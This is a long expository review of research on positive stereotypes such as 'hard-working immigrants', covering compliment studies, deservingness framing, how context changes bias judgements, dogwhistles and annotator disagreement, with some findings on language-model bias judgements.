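If a true and friendly generalisation harms the people it describes, that would be a good reason to flag it. In *When Compliments Fail to Flatter*, Siy and Cheryan (2013) report five studies of how people react to remarks such as "Asians are good at math" and "women are nurturing". American-born Asian Americans and women who heard such a remark from someone outside their group felt worse and thought less of the speaker than those who heard no stereotype. Their sense of being "lumped together" with the rest of their group statistically accounted for the reaction.

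In 2016, the same two researchers published five more experiments, testing whether people also suspect that the compliment hides insults. In one, 206 Asian Americans imagined scenes in which somebody attributed one of four favourable traits, such as being hard-working, to Asians. A comparison group imagined the same scenes without the remark. The table shows average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7, with the rating after the compliment first.

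| Compliment | Speaker also has negative beliefs about us | Speaker is prejudiced | Speaker sees me only as a group member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women are nurturing or gentle (imagined) | 3.62 vs 2.34 | 4.19 vs 1.50 | 5.51 vs 3.44 |
| Asians are hard-working, ambitious, intelligent or good at maths (imagined) | 3.73 vs 2.37 | 4.25 vs 1.97 | 5.17 vs 3.26 |
| "I know all Asians are good at math" (said in person) | 2.87 vs 2.38 | 4.13 vs 2.03 | 5.33 vs 3.89 |

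In the live-conversation experiment, the comparison group also heard their partner mention their race, but without a compliment, so the mention of race alone can't explain the whole reaction.

The innuendo effect described earlier, in which praise for competence makes a person seem less warm, can't explain it either. When Siy and Cheryan left out negative traits related to coldness, the Asian Americans still suspected the speaker of holding other negative beliefs about them, such as that they were bad drivers. In an experiment with 106 Asian American men, participants also expected the speaker to hold more negative beliefs about whichever group the imagined compliment named, Asians or men.

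The suspicions were mild, though, since all three averages after a compliment are below 4, the middle of the scale. The ratings of prejudice rose much more. People may have thought the speaker prejudiced because they suspected hidden insults, or the other way round, and the statistics fitted both. A further experiment with 116 Asian Americans supports the first explanation. They read a white person's answers to a questionnaire, which endorsed favourable stereotypes of Asians, and rated him less prejudiced if he had also rejected unfavourable ones (2.06 against 3.44). Siy and Cheryan don't recommend adding a disclaimer to a compliment, because listeners may hear it as a sign of the beliefs it denies.

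These reactions may depend on culture. In the 2013 studies, Siy and Cheryan found that people who see themselves mainly as separate individuals reacted more negatively than people who see themselves mainly through their relationships with others. This difference appeared both when they compared cultures and when they influenced how participants saw themselves.

Morinaga, Funada and colleagues (2018), in *Negative effects of positive stereotypes*, followed up the later work with two studies in Japan, which psychologists usually describe as less individualistic than the United States. Women students imagined a volunteer recruiter saying that women are good at looking after people, or a professor saying that women are cooperative. The first study had 81 participants, split between the two scenes, and the second had 35. Ratings ran from 1 to 5, and the rating after the compliment is again listed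 first.

| Scene | Negative beliefs | Prejudice | Lumped together | Pictured the speaker as a man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter, first study | 2.40 vs 2.53 | 2.91 vs 1.74 | 2.79 vs 1.83 | 45% |
| Professor, first study | 2.79 vs 2.15 | 3.39 vs 2.68 | 3.56 vs 2.27 | 100% |
| Professor, second study | 2.54 vs 2.40 | 3.94 vs 1.71 | 3.82 vs 1.86 | 56% |

The Japanese women felt lumped together in every case, so this feeling isn't peculiar to individualist cultures. Siy and Cheryan could still be right that individualists react more strongly, since Morinaga and colleagues had no American group for comparison. The women's suspicion of hidden insults clearly increased only in the scene where every woman who heard the compliment had pictured a man saying it. Perhaps people are more suspicious of compliments from outside their own group, but with about 20 women in each condition, the pattern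 could be due to chance.

Defenders of the phrase say that immigrants welcome it, and many probably do, especially those who are used to hearing that they live on benefits. The Asian Americans in the 2013 studies were born in the United States, and people who grew up elsewhere might mind a compliment to their group less. An immigrant who says "we work hard" at a public meeting is also speaking as a member of the group. But the phrase also affects people who don't enjoy it, so the cannery's immigrant with a bad back would have reason to object even if most of the others were proud to read it.

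### Whether the praise makes welcome conditional

He worries that if immigrants are welcome because they work hard, those who can't work are not welcome. The Migrants' Rights Network booklet makes the same charge. This differs from the complaint about being lumped together, because it can apply to a phrase that isn't a stereotype. "Visas should go to hard-working immigrants" makes no generalisation about immigrants, yet it makes hard work a condition more plainly than "Immigrants work hard" does.

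The American survey suggests that people do contrast hard work with need. Savaş and colleagues used factor analysis, which looks for words that tend to go together, to see which traits people gave to the same groups. The main dimension had "fearful", "fragile", "needy", "desperate", "scared", "sad", "weak" and "humble" at one end and "hardworking" alone at the other. A second dimension ran from words that suggest a drain on the country, such as "welfare seeker", to words that suggest an asset, such as "skilled".

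| Immigrant groups | How participants described them |
|---|---|
| British, Canadian, German, South Asian, English-speaking, professional, skilled, documented | Hard-working and an asset |
| Mexican, Irish, Polish | Fairly hard-working, but more of a drain |
| Syrian, refugees, asylum-seekers | The most vulnerable adults, and a drain |
| "Immigrant" with no further description | Somewhat vulnerable, and a drain |

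The last row, for Mexican immigrants, shows that people can see a group as hard-working without seeing it as an asset. "Hard-working" was the most common word overall, but each score combines many words, and people who call immigrants hard-working can also associate them with poverty and welfare.

A second survey, of 270 people in 2018, combined two descriptions at a time. On a scale from 1 (vulnerable) to 5 (hard-working), groups with two high-status descriptions, such as documented Canadians, averaged 4.01. Groups with two low-status descriptions, such as undocumented Mexicans, averaged 3.35, and groups with one of each averaged 3.67.

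Hard work and vulnerability are less clearly opposed than a reader would expect from the names of these scales. Of the nine words, "hardworking" had the weakest link to the first dimension (−0.43, compared with 0.83 for "fearful"). The analysis recorded only whether anyone had used a word for a group, and this word was so common that somebody probably used it for most of the 31 groups. The contrast may therefore depend on a few groups for which nobody used it. In the second survey, four of the five items on the scale measured vulnerability and only one measured hard work, so a high score mostly means that people did not see the group as needy.

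Researchers use the term "deservingness" for judgements about who ought to receive help or acceptance. A common scheme, CARIN, lists five grounds for these judgements: control over one's situation, attitude, reciprocity (what a person gives back), identity and need. "Hard-working" appeals mainly to reciprocity. *Settlement deservingness perceptions of climate change, economic, and political migrant groups* (2025), a study of attitudes across party lines, cites earlier research in which people within a country largely agreed about which migrants deserve to settle, whatever their politics. If so, a writer who praises immigrants' work appeals to a standard that many readers already hold, although repeating that standard may strengthen it.

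In *Discrimination and deservingness*, De Coninck, Steeman and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,000 adults in Belgium about discrimination on the grounds of ethnicity, religion and language. Respondents who emphasised migrants' willingness to integrate, their cultural similarity or their responsibility for having migrated found discrimination more acceptable, while those who emphasised migrants' contributions found it less acceptable on all three grounds. This counts against the idea that valuing work goes with a general readiness to exclude. But the survey's questions about discrimination don't rule out that someone could oppose discrimination against Muslims who work and still want to refuse benefits to anyone who doesn't work.

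There is also some evidence that people raise the standard when they learn that immigrants meet it. In *Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes*, Bhatiya and Landgrave (2024) gave Americans accurate information about Mexican immigrants' use of welfare. The information had little effect on their attitudes to immigration, but those who received it thought a smaller share of immigrants should have access to welfare than those who didn't. Bhatiya and Landgrave call their evidence that people raise the standard suggestive, but it points to a risk in defending people by their conduct, since an opponent can accept the facts and ask for better conduct.

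### Whether the praise persuades

Someone who answers "Immigrants are lazy" with "Immigrants work hard" is still generalising about immigrants. Anyone defending the reply has to argue that it does enough good to justify the generalisation, and so has to dispute the premise that even kind stereotyping is worth flagging. The evidence here is more direct, because several studies tested messages about immigrants' effort.

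Alesina and colleagues showed some of their respondents a short video about a day in the life of an immigrant who works long hours, studies at night and hopes to start a small business. Others saw a video about how many immigrants their country has, or where they come from, or no video. The story about the hard-working woman had these effects, compared with no video:

- The share who said that poor immigrants are poor through lack of effort fell by about 5 percentage points, from 36%. The change was almost the same in an American follow-up one to two weeks later.
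- An overall index of support for immigration rose by 0.07 standard deviations, which is small but about twice the effect of the video about numbers.
- The share who wanted immigrants to become eligible for benefits soon after arriving rose by 2 points, from 49%.
- Respondents agreed slightly more that the government should care equally about everyone.

The last two results are hard to reconcile with a simple version of the worry about conditional welcome. A story that praised work made people a little more generous with benefits, although it might have persuaded them that immigrants should manage without benefits. However, the survey had no separate question about immigrants who can't work, who are the people the worry is about.

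The story had less effect on support for redistribution in general. Respondents who were asked about immigration first preferred lower taxes on the richest 1% (by about 2 percentage points) and gave less to charity, even though the later questions didn't mention immigrants. Alesina and colleagues think that any video about immigrants has the same effect, and that the story of hard work offset more of it than the other videos did, but not all of it. A defence of immigrants can therefore reduce support for redistribution even when people believe it, because it brings immigrants to mind.

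Sijilmassi and colleagues (2025) tested the approach around elections in *Information about Immigrants' Deservingness Reduces Misperceptions and Opposition to Immigration*. In their first study, 474 people judged varied descriptions of immigrants. They viewed low-status immigrants more favourably if they saw signs of deservingness, such as an intention to contribute or efforts to overcome hardship. Two larger studies followed 1,506 and 1,255 people for a week during the 2024 European and French parliamentary elections. Information that stressed these qualities corrected many of the participants' mistaken beliefs about immigrants. It lowered their opposition to immigration only a little, and it changed their votes for anti-immigration parties even less.

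The favourable result in the first study can also support the critics. If low-status immigrants do better when they show effort, those who show none do worse by comparison, and the experiment measured the preference that worries Migrants' Rights Network. The information may have been persuasive because people already judged immigrants by their effort.

Stressing immigrants' hardship instead of their achievements, as some critics want writers to do, may lead readers to divide them by race. In *Narratives Shape Cognitive Representations*, stories of achievement made participants picture immigrants of different nationalities as more alike, and were associated with a preference for fewer immigration restrictions. Stories of struggle, like stories of crime, made participants mentally group Germans with Russians and Syrians with Mexicans, a split that seems to follow race.

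### What the evidence supports for this phrase

None of these experiments tested the phrase "hard-working immigrants" on readers. Siy and Cheryan studied the most similar trait, but their participants were Asian Americans who imagined somebody praising Asians in front of them. Morinaga and colleagues studied Japanese women, and Kay and colleagues studied beliefs about Black people's athletic ability. These results make it plausible that some immigrants would hear an insult behind the phrase and that some readers would become more likely to see immigrants as different by nature. But newspapers and politicians address many people at once, so a reader may take their remarks less personally than a classmate's.

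The studies of immigrants tested stories and information that give reasons to believe immigrants work hard. Putting "hard-working" before "immigrants" in a speech gives no such reasons, so it probably has less effect than Alesina and colleagues' video, and even the video's effect was small.

"Immigrants work hard" is best described as an explicit positive stereotype, and "Hard-working immigrants kept the cannery open this winter" as a report that contains no stereotype. "This country depends on its hard-working immigrants" can be read with or without the stereotype, so "possible positive stereotype" is a more defensible label than "biased", though datasets don't always offer it. Whether to flag a stereotype that is friendly, and perhaps true, depends on the editor's standard and the purpose of the sentence. The case for flagging a sentence is strongest when the writer uses hard work to decide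 who should get something, as in "Visas should go to hard-working immigrants." An editor who looked only for stereotypes would miss that sentence, because it doesn't stereotype immigrants.

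## How context changes the verdict

A full sentence settles some questions about the phrase "hard-working immigrants", but the sentence also has a context, which includes who wrote it, when and where they wrote it, and what they were responding to. Changing one of these at a time while keeping the words the same helps to show the effect of each.

### The same words in two settings

A preceding message can change what a phrase conveys. "Hard-working immigrants" describes what some people did when it answers "Who kept the cannery open this winter?", but it makes hard work a condition for a visa when it answers "Who should get visas?"

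*Detecting Online Hate Speech Using Context Aware Models* (2017) cites a comment posted under a Fox News story about work requirements for food stamps, an American benefit. The comment read "Just remember no trabjo no cervesa", misspelt Spanish for "no work, no beer". The researchers took it to imply that Latino immigrants abuse food stamps. If a builder sent the same message to friends who were slow to finish a fence, it would imply nothing about benefits.

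The speaker's group can matter even when the claim stays the same. Suppose an immigrant and a coworker born in the town both say "Immigrants work hard." The immigrant is partly describing herself and may be answering an insult, while the local is describing other people. Judging by Siy and Cheryan's studies of compliments from outsiders, the local's remark is more likely to make immigrants feel lumped together.

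Quotation changes who is committed to a claim. A columnist who writes "Immigrants are lazy" asserts it. If she writes that the mayor told the council "Immigrants are lazy", her sentence is evidence of the mayor's attitude but only weak evidence of her own. The effect on readers may change less, because they still encounter the stereotype.

Readers in another place may lack the knowledge that an inference depends on. "My neighbour is Polish, so I asked him about the boiler" makes sense in London, where the Polish plumber is a familiar stereotype. In a city without this stereotype, readers would look for another explanation, such as that the boiler came from Poland.

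The decade can matter for the same reason. In 1988, George H. W. Bush's presidential campaign ran a television advertisement about Willie Horton, a Black man who had committed violent crimes while on leave from prison. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) tracked who used his name in Congress. In 1988 these speakers were extremely conservative, but after critics called the advertisement racist, the name quickly became associated with more liberal speakers. "Remember Willie Horton" would probably have been a warning about crime in 1988 but about racist campaigning a few years later.

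### A slur its targets have reclaimed

A slur picks out a group and expresses an attitude towards it, usually contempt. Members of the group sometimes adopt the word for themselves, which linguists call reclamation. A woman who captions a photo of her friends at a Pride march "What a bunch of queers" is probably being affectionate. A stranger who posts the same photo with the same caption may be jeering. The captions refer to the same people but express opposite attitudes, so the speaker's identity affects what the caption means as well as its likely effect.

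According to *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024), whether a slur is harmful sometimes depends on the speaker's identity. Annotators often don't know who the speaker is. In *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024), the verdict on one sample depended on whether a racial slur was hostile or reclaimed, but annotators had instructions not to guess who was speaking.

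In *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026) used a language model to estimate from a tweet and its author's profile whether the author belonged to the LGBTQ+ community. They added this estimate to a system for detecting reclaimed slurs in Italian and Spanish, but the system did only about as well as a strong baseline. Guessing somebody's sexuality from how they write may also rely on stereotypes.

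Even a correct guess wouldn't settle the matter, since a gay man can use a slur with contempt for other gay men. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) reports that attitudes to reclaimed slurs vary within the communities concerned, so some of the woman's friends might dislike her caption even if she meant it affectionately.

### A stereotype quoted in order to reject it

An editor might write, "People say immigrants are lazy. The cannery's night shift proves them wrong." A reader who saw only the first sentence could reasonably flag it as biased, but the second shows that the editor rejects the stereotype. The experiments on phrases such as "not stupid" suggest that her rebuttal could still remind readers of the insult.

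Replies to prejudice can also look like attacks when read alone. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from comments on news sites. One person complained that some people had ruined the environment in their own country and "now they are coming here to do the same". Someone replied by asking whether the writer was "just revealing your innate bigotry and racism". Of the annotators who saw only the reply, 70% considered it toxic, but none of those who also saw the first comment did.

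Quotation can be hard to recognise, especially in speech. Annotators in the speech study had persistent trouble telling a speaker's own views from quotation or reading aloud, even when the text was a recognisable Bible passage. Quotation also doesn't prove that a writer disagrees with the quoted words. A columnist who regularly prints other people's insults about immigrants, and never answers them, may be using quotation to express the same views without taking responsibility for them.

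### Political language with two audiences

A dogwhistle is an expression that conveys one thing to most people and something else to part of the audience. In *Dogwhistles, Political Manipulation, and Philosophy of Language*, Saul (2018) distinguishes two main kinds. An overt dogwhistle is a coded message that its intended audience recognises. For example, when George W. Bush spoke of "wonder-working power" in 2003, most people heard ordinary political rhetoric, but fundamentalist Christians use the phrase for the power of Christ. A covert dogwhistle influences people without their noticing.

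Saul's evidence for the covert kind includes an experiment on the phrase "inner city". Researchers asked one group of Americans whether to spend money on prisons for "violent criminals" or on programmes against poverty, and asked a second group the same question about "violent inner city criminals". In the second group, people who held negative stereotypes of Black people and thought the justice system was racially fair were more likely to favour prisons, while people with the opposite views were more likely to oppose them. In the first group, racial attitudes made no difference. The phrase had led people to apply their existing racial attitudes to a question that didn't mention race.

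Another of Saul's examples is an advertisement that researchers made for George W. Bush, which attacked wasteful government spending and promised health care to "every hard-working American". Even with neutral pictures, it increased the influence of viewers' racial resentment on their choice of candidate. When the same script ran over favourable pictures of Black families, racial attitudes no longer predicted the choice. Saul attributes the effect to the talk of spending. The researchers didn't test the phrases separately, so "hard-working" may have contributed nothing.

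The philosopher Jason Stanley argues that repeated association can make a suggestion part of a word's meaning. On his view, "welfare" now conveys that Black people are lazy, and a speaker can't cancel this. Saul's counterexample is a Black speaker who tells a left-wing Black audience that her mother was on welfare while earning an engineering degree that lifted the family out of poverty. The remark surely doesn't suggest that Black people are lazy. Stanley could reply that the story is powerful because listeners know the association, but then the association would be something listeners bring to the word, which is closer to Saul's view.

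People can also pass on a dogwhistle by accident. Saul argues that journalists who replayed the Willie Horton advertisement spread its effect, although many did not intend to appeal to racism. The advertisement's effect on viewers is therefore poor evidence of a journalist's attitude.

Mendelsohn and colleagues' glossary of 340 dogwhistles lists "hardworking Americans" as a racial one. They warn that innocent uses of most entries may be more common than coded ones, so a match with the glossary is only a reason to look more closely. They also found that Google's Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector, gave hateful sentences lower toxicity scores when dogwhistles replaced the group names.

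A later paper, *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (Kruk, Marchini and colleagues, 2024), tested whether people and models could tell coded uses of a word from innocent ones. One such word was "soy", which usually means a food but can also mock men as weak and effeminate. Of 100 sentences, 50 contained a dogwhistle, 25 used a listed word innocently and 25 had no listed word. Crowd workers correctly judged whether a dogwhistle was present 67% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 85% of the time without seeing any examples first. But flagging every listed word regardless of context would have been correct 75% of the time. *Making FETCH! Happen* (2024) raises the further problem that models may have seen known dogwhistles in training and so do better on them than they would on new ones.

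### Showing annotators the conversation

Several experiments have compared judgments of the same texts with and without the preceding conversation. The judgments were about toxicity, abuse or hate, so they are only an indirect guide to stereotypes, which can be polite.

In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) had two groups of annotators judge whether 250 random comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages were toxic. One group saw each comment alone, and the other also saw the previous comment and the discussion's title. The groups disagreed on only 13 comments (5.2%). The group with context judged nine of these toxic, and the group without it judged the other four toxic.

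Context looks unimportant here because annotators judged nearly all the comments harmless with or without it. They judged 11 comments toxic without context and 16 with it. The two groups disagreed about 13 of the 20 comments that at least one group judged toxic.

Xenos and colleagues repeated the comparison with 10,000 random comments from news sites and found almost the same rate of change. Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021), in *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, used tweets from an abuse-detection dataset. Yu, Blanco and Hong (2022), in *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection*, searched Reddit for hate words and collected comments that contained them, as well as replies to those comments. Their annotators labeled comments as hate, neutral or counter-hate (opposing someone else's hate).

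| Study | Texts | Context shown | Labels that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pavlopoulos and colleagues | 250 random Wikipedia comments | Previous comment and title | 5.2% |
| Xenos and colleagues | 10,000 random news comments | Previous comment | 5.3% |
| Menini and colleagues | 8,018 tweets from an abuse dataset | All earlier messages | At least 8.4% |
| Yu and colleagues | 6,846 Reddit comments found through hate words | Previous comment | About 38% |

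The last two percentages were calculated from the published tables. Yu and colleagues write that judgements changed for most comments, but their table implies that this was true mainly of counter-hate. Only 26% of the comments that annotators labelled counter-hate in context had received that label when shown without context.

Sampling explains much of the difference between the studies. A random sample is mostly comments that nobody would call toxic, while a search for hate words finds many borderline cases. Xenos and colleagues tested this by training a model to pick out 250 comments whose verdicts were likely to depend on context. These were more sensitive to context than 250 random comments.

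The effect of context also depends on the task. Annotators can hardly recognise that a comment opposes hate if they can't see the hate it responds to, and three labels leave more room for change than two. A yes-or-no label can also hide smaller shifts. In the study by Xenos and colleagues, the share of annotators who considered a comment toxic changed for 33.9% of comments, but the yes-or-no label changed for only 5.3%. Some of these changes are probably noise, because different people rated the comments with and without context.

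Context also changed verdicts in different directions. On Wikipedia it made more comments seem toxic, since a remark like "Great argument!" can seem sarcastic after an insult. Among the tweets it reduced the share judged abusive from 18% to 10%, often because earlier messages showed that people who swore at each other were joking. The correlation between swearing and the label "abusive" fell from 0.77 to 0.39 once annotators could see the thread.

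For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write harmless and harmful conversations around existing posts. The added context tended to make posts about Muslims, women and Black people seem toxic, and posts about five other groups seem harmless. Because the conversations were artificial, the study shows that context can change how a post is judged, but not how often this happens.

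Giving a language model the surrounding conversation doesn't necessarily make it judge as people do. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, measured how much more likely a reply was to be judged toxic if the comment it answered was toxic. With the earlier comment visible, this ratio rose from 2.48 to 3.36 for human annotators but fell for all seven language models tested.

### Models given a place, a date or a vaguer name

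Language models' choices also vary with context. *Contextual StereoSet* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) adapted a benchmark in which a model chooses among a stereotype, its opposite and an unrelated option. The study kept the options fixed but changed the stated country, the year, the style of the conversation and whether the observer was similar or dissimilar. The model had to pick what "most people would consider typical".

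The table shows how many percentage points more often six models chose the stereotype in the first setting than in the second. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Model | Gossip vs direct statement | Dissimilar vs similar observer | 1990 vs 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE 4.5 | 4.0* | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.1* | 0.1 | 5.1* |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 3.1* | 13.3* | 6.4* |
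| Gemini Flash Lite | 7.0* | 3.0 | 9.1* |
| Grok 4.1 | 1.0 | 11.7* | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 4.8* | 3.2* | 4.9* |

Place mattered as well. DeepSeek's rate of choosing stereotypes ranged from 60% to 76% across combinations of country and year. In a test with more items and fewer settings, all five open-weight models chose more stereotypes for 1990 than for 2030, but gossip made the Llama and Mistral models choose fewer.

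Basu and Chakraborty accept that their question may measure knowledge of stereotypes rather than bias. A model that expects people in 1990 to have held more stereotypes could be right about history. The effect of the observer is harder to defend, because what most people consider typical shouldn't depend on who is watching. In either case, a score from one setting is weak evidence of what the model will do in another.

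A name inside a sentence provides context too. In *How Stable are LLM Bias Judgments?*, Maab, Hassan and Haider (2026) took about 3,700 sentences from American news and replaced the names of politicians, groups or institutions with a pronoun or a vague description. For example, in a sentence comparing Black Lives Matter to a religious cult, they changed the name to "they" or "the movement". They then asked language models whether each sentence was biased and whether it leaned left, right or neither.

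At least one of these replacements changed Qwen-14B's verdict on bias for 4.4% of sentences and its political label for 24.7%. Maab and colleagues conclude that judgements of bias are fairly stable, but the published scores imply that this model called roughly nine in ten of the original sentences biased, when only about half were, so its verdicts had little room to change. Many changes in the political label may have been reasonable, because an attack on "a politician" gives the reader less reason to call the writer left-wing or right-wing than an attack on a named politician.

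### What a default reading can support

Even if context can always change the verdict, readers can still judge some things about a phrase on its own, because part of what it expresses usually stays the same across contexts. For example, "Immigrants are lazy" expresses the same stereotype whether the mayor asserts it or a columnist quotes him.

The default reading of a phrase is what readers would normally take it to mean without special information about its setting. Some phrases leave little room for any other reading. Fus-Holmedal (2025), in *Linguistic Plausible Deniability*, argues that no context allows "All X are Y" to mean that some X are not Y. This is slightly too strong, since an immigrant who mutters "All immigrants are lazy" at the end of a 14-hour shift is obviously being ironic. But the irony depends on the shift, so a writer who publishes the sentence without such context can't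 reasonably complain if readers take it literally.

A default reading can therefore support a claim about what a sentence states, and it can put the burden of explanation on a writer who meant something else. It can also show when more context is needed. Xenos and colleagues used a model to find context-sensitive comments without giving it the messages those comments answered.

A default reading, made without context, is weak evidence for an accusation. In the Wikipedia experiment, only 9 of the 239 comments that looked harmless alone looked toxic in context, but 4 of the 11 that looked toxic alone no longer did. At least 46% of the tweets that looked abusive alone lost that label when annotators saw the thread. A moderator who relied on default readings would often have punished people for jokes between friends. A default reading also cannot establish that a slur is hostile or that a politician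 is using coded language.

"This country depends on its hard-working immigrants" could refer to some immigrants or to immigrants in general, and neither reading is the clear default. An annotator who sees the sentence alone should be able to answer "depends on the context". If the only choices are "biased" and "not biased", the annotator has to guess the missing context, and the label will reflect that guess.

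## Why readers differ, and whether one of them is right

Context settles some disagreements about whether a sentence such as "This country depends on its hard-working immigrants" is biased. But two people who read it in the same editorial and know who wrote it can still disagree. Some possible causes are trivial, while others would mean that neither person is wrong.

### Five sources of disagreement

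At least five things can divide readers who have the same text and context, and each should leave a different trace in the data.

| Source | How it could divide two readers of the sentence | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | One of them clicks the wrong box | That reader gives a different verdict on a second look |
| Different reading | One takes the sentence to be about some immigrants, the other about all of them | Their paraphrases differ |
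| Background knowledge | Only one knows that the writer's party uses the phrase when it calls for deportations | The other changes their verdict after learning this |
| Threshold | Both see a faint generalisation, but only one thinks a faint one is enough | They rank sentences in the same order, but one flags more of them |
| Moral standard | Both think the sentence values immigrants for their work, but only one objects to that | They agree on the paraphrase and the facts, and still disagree |

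Researchers often combine several of these. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) uses "subjectivity" for anything that depends on an annotator's values, feelings or beliefs. According to *Beyond Consensus* (2026), an earlier study by Sandri and colleagues found that subjectivity was the main source of disagreement about offensive language. That finding doesn't show whether the annotators had different values or just knew different things, and a conversation could remove only the differences in knowledge.

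Unclear instructions can add to any of these problems. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of "Berlin decided", in which annotators could label Berlin as a place or an organisation unless the instructions specify which. Likewise, if annotators are asked only whether a phrase is "biased", one may judge the writer's attitude and another the effect on readers.

Readers can change their judgments considerably when they reread a text. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), annotators scored how subjective texts were, and two of them later rescored some of the texts. Their second scores correlated with each other at 0.678, more strongly than either annotator's second scores correlated with their own first scores. Some increase in agreement was likely anyway, because the researchers had included texts on which the first scores were far apart. Still,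 a score that an annotator later changes is weak evidence of a lasting disagreement.

Different readings are harder to detect because they don't always produce different labels. In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023), annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another and explained their answers. In about 13% of the dataset, people who chose the same label had understood the text differently. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), which uses the same dataset, reports that annotators chose a single label 83% of the time, although they could choose several. Most had a clear view, so much of the variation came from differences between people rather than individual doubt.

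*Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026) contains a likely example of different thresholds. A new annotator found stigma in 66.7% of items, while two returning annotators found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. If only their thresholds differed, the new annotator should have flagged nearly everything the others did. Judging by the published agreement figures, this is roughly what happened. The new annotator flagged about 85–95% of the items that each of the others flagged, compared with the 67% expected if their judgements had been unrelated.

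The same figures imply that each returning annotator flagged only about 40–50% of the items the other flagged. Their thresholds were similar, so their disagreement must have had another cause. Differences in threshold can therefore explain most of one disagreement in a dataset and very little of another.

### What annotators believe about the group

For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 Americans to rate how racist they found 15 social media posts, without defining "racist" for them. Five of the posts were anti-Black, such as "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference." Participants also answered questions about their politics and beliefs, including some from a scale that measures racist beliefs.

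People with higher scores on that scale tended to rate the anti-Black posts as less racist (a correlation of −0.574). The scale accounted for about a third of the variation between people's average ratings (the square of the correlation is about 0.33). People who believed more strongly that hate speech is harmful tended to give higher ratings (0.528), and more conservative people tended to give lower ones (−0.441). Black and white participants did not differ significantly in how racist they rated the posts, though Black participants found them slightly more offensive.

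A difference in thresholds can't explain this result, because people who scored higher on racist beliefs rated posts in African American English as slightly more racist, not less. But part of the correlation may come from an overlap between the scale and the posts. The scale partly measures whether someone denies racial inequality, and one post included the claim that anti-Black racism "isn't that big of a deal". People seldom call an opinion racist if they hold it themselves. The ratings also don't show whether participants disagreed about the facts of racial inequality or about what counts as racist given those facts.

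In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes* (2023), Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues looked at annotators' own stereotypes. They asked 857 American adults to rate a typical member of each of eight groups, including immigrants, on friendliness, helpfulness, peacefulness and intelligence. The participants then judged 56 posts about these groups. The researchers had chosen these posts because trained annotators had disagreed about them.

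For each extra point participants gave a group for intelligence, on an eight-point scale, they labeled posts about that group "hate speech" about 3% more often, or roughly 23% more often at the highest rating than at the lowest. Each extra point also cut the odds of disagreeing with other participants by about a quarter. Ratings of the group's warmth (the average of the other three traits) made no significant difference. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggest that people are more alert to attacks on groups they respect, and may ignore attacks on groups they consider incompetent.

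If that is right, someone who thinks well of immigrants may notice an insult to them more readily, but won't necessarily notice a problem with praise. A reader convinced that immigrants work hard might see "hard-working immigrants" as a plain description. The study didn't test this.

### How readers explain what they see

Ratings show that people differ, and explanations can help show why. For the Open-Stereotype corpus, the collection of Italian texts mentioned earlier, Lo and colleagues had five annotators mark the words that expressed a stereotype and restate it as a simple sentence. The researchers condensed the resulting 3,578 annotations into 576 distinct stereotypes. Three of the annotators then sorted the common ones into ten categories and merged those into five.

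One tweet describes a morning in court when 19 foreign defendants failed to appear and all four Italian defendants appeared. It concludes that "they all come here to commit a crime". Restatements of this tweet included "foreigners commit crimes", which is about conduct, and "immigrants are sneaky", which is about character. The annotators also sorted laziness differently. One had a "Lazy" category, which she merged into "Exploiters". Another put "Loafers" under "Do not contribute", and the third had no category for laziness.

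These differences may affect how people read the running example, "hard-working immigrants". Someone who thinks of laziness as exploitation may take the phrase to deny that immigrants take advantage of the country, while someone who thinks of it as a failure to contribute may take the phrase to be about what immigrants give back. But people had so few instructions for the sorting that some of the variation may only reflect how they like to organise a list. The corpus also contains only texts already marked as stereotyped, so it shows disagreement about which stereotype a text contains, not about whether it contains one.

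*A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger audit, in which language models played people of different races, genders and political views and made everyday choices. The simulated groups chose differently in hundreds of cases. In August and October 2026, 500 American participants saw pairs of these cases and picked which one deserved priority in a review of AI bias, making 8,010 comparisons.

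Participants who saw the same pair agreed 52.9% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. Alexander and colleagues found that those who explained their choices tended to ask whether belonging to the group was a legitimate reason for the choice, and whether the pattern matched what they expected of the group. The table shows how many explanations fell into each combination of answers.

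| | The pattern matches expectations | It contradicts them, or there are none |
|---|---|---|
| Group membership is not a legitimate reason | Flagged as stereotyping (40) | Flagged as arbitrary (27) |
| Group membership is a legitimate reason | Passed over as realistic (28) | Flagged as a distortion (51) |

The table's rows concern a moral standard and its columns a belief about the group, so it separates two sources of disagreement that a simple rating would mix. In one case, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger rang the doorbell. One participant objected that this made women seem scared, while another accepted it because "it definitely fits" that a woman would use the siren.

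The researchers analysed explanations from 88 participants. Eight of them defended a pattern by appealing to a stereotype, in 13 explanations altogether. In nine other explanations, participants rejected a pattern because it contradicted a stereotype. For example, when male characters called a caregiver more often than female characters did, a participant doubted the numbers because "Women are more attentive to children's needs for sure." Both kinds of explanation were rare, and participants were judging the choices of simulated people, not phrases. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about using agreement as a test of bias, since a panel could overlook a stereotype that all its members believe.

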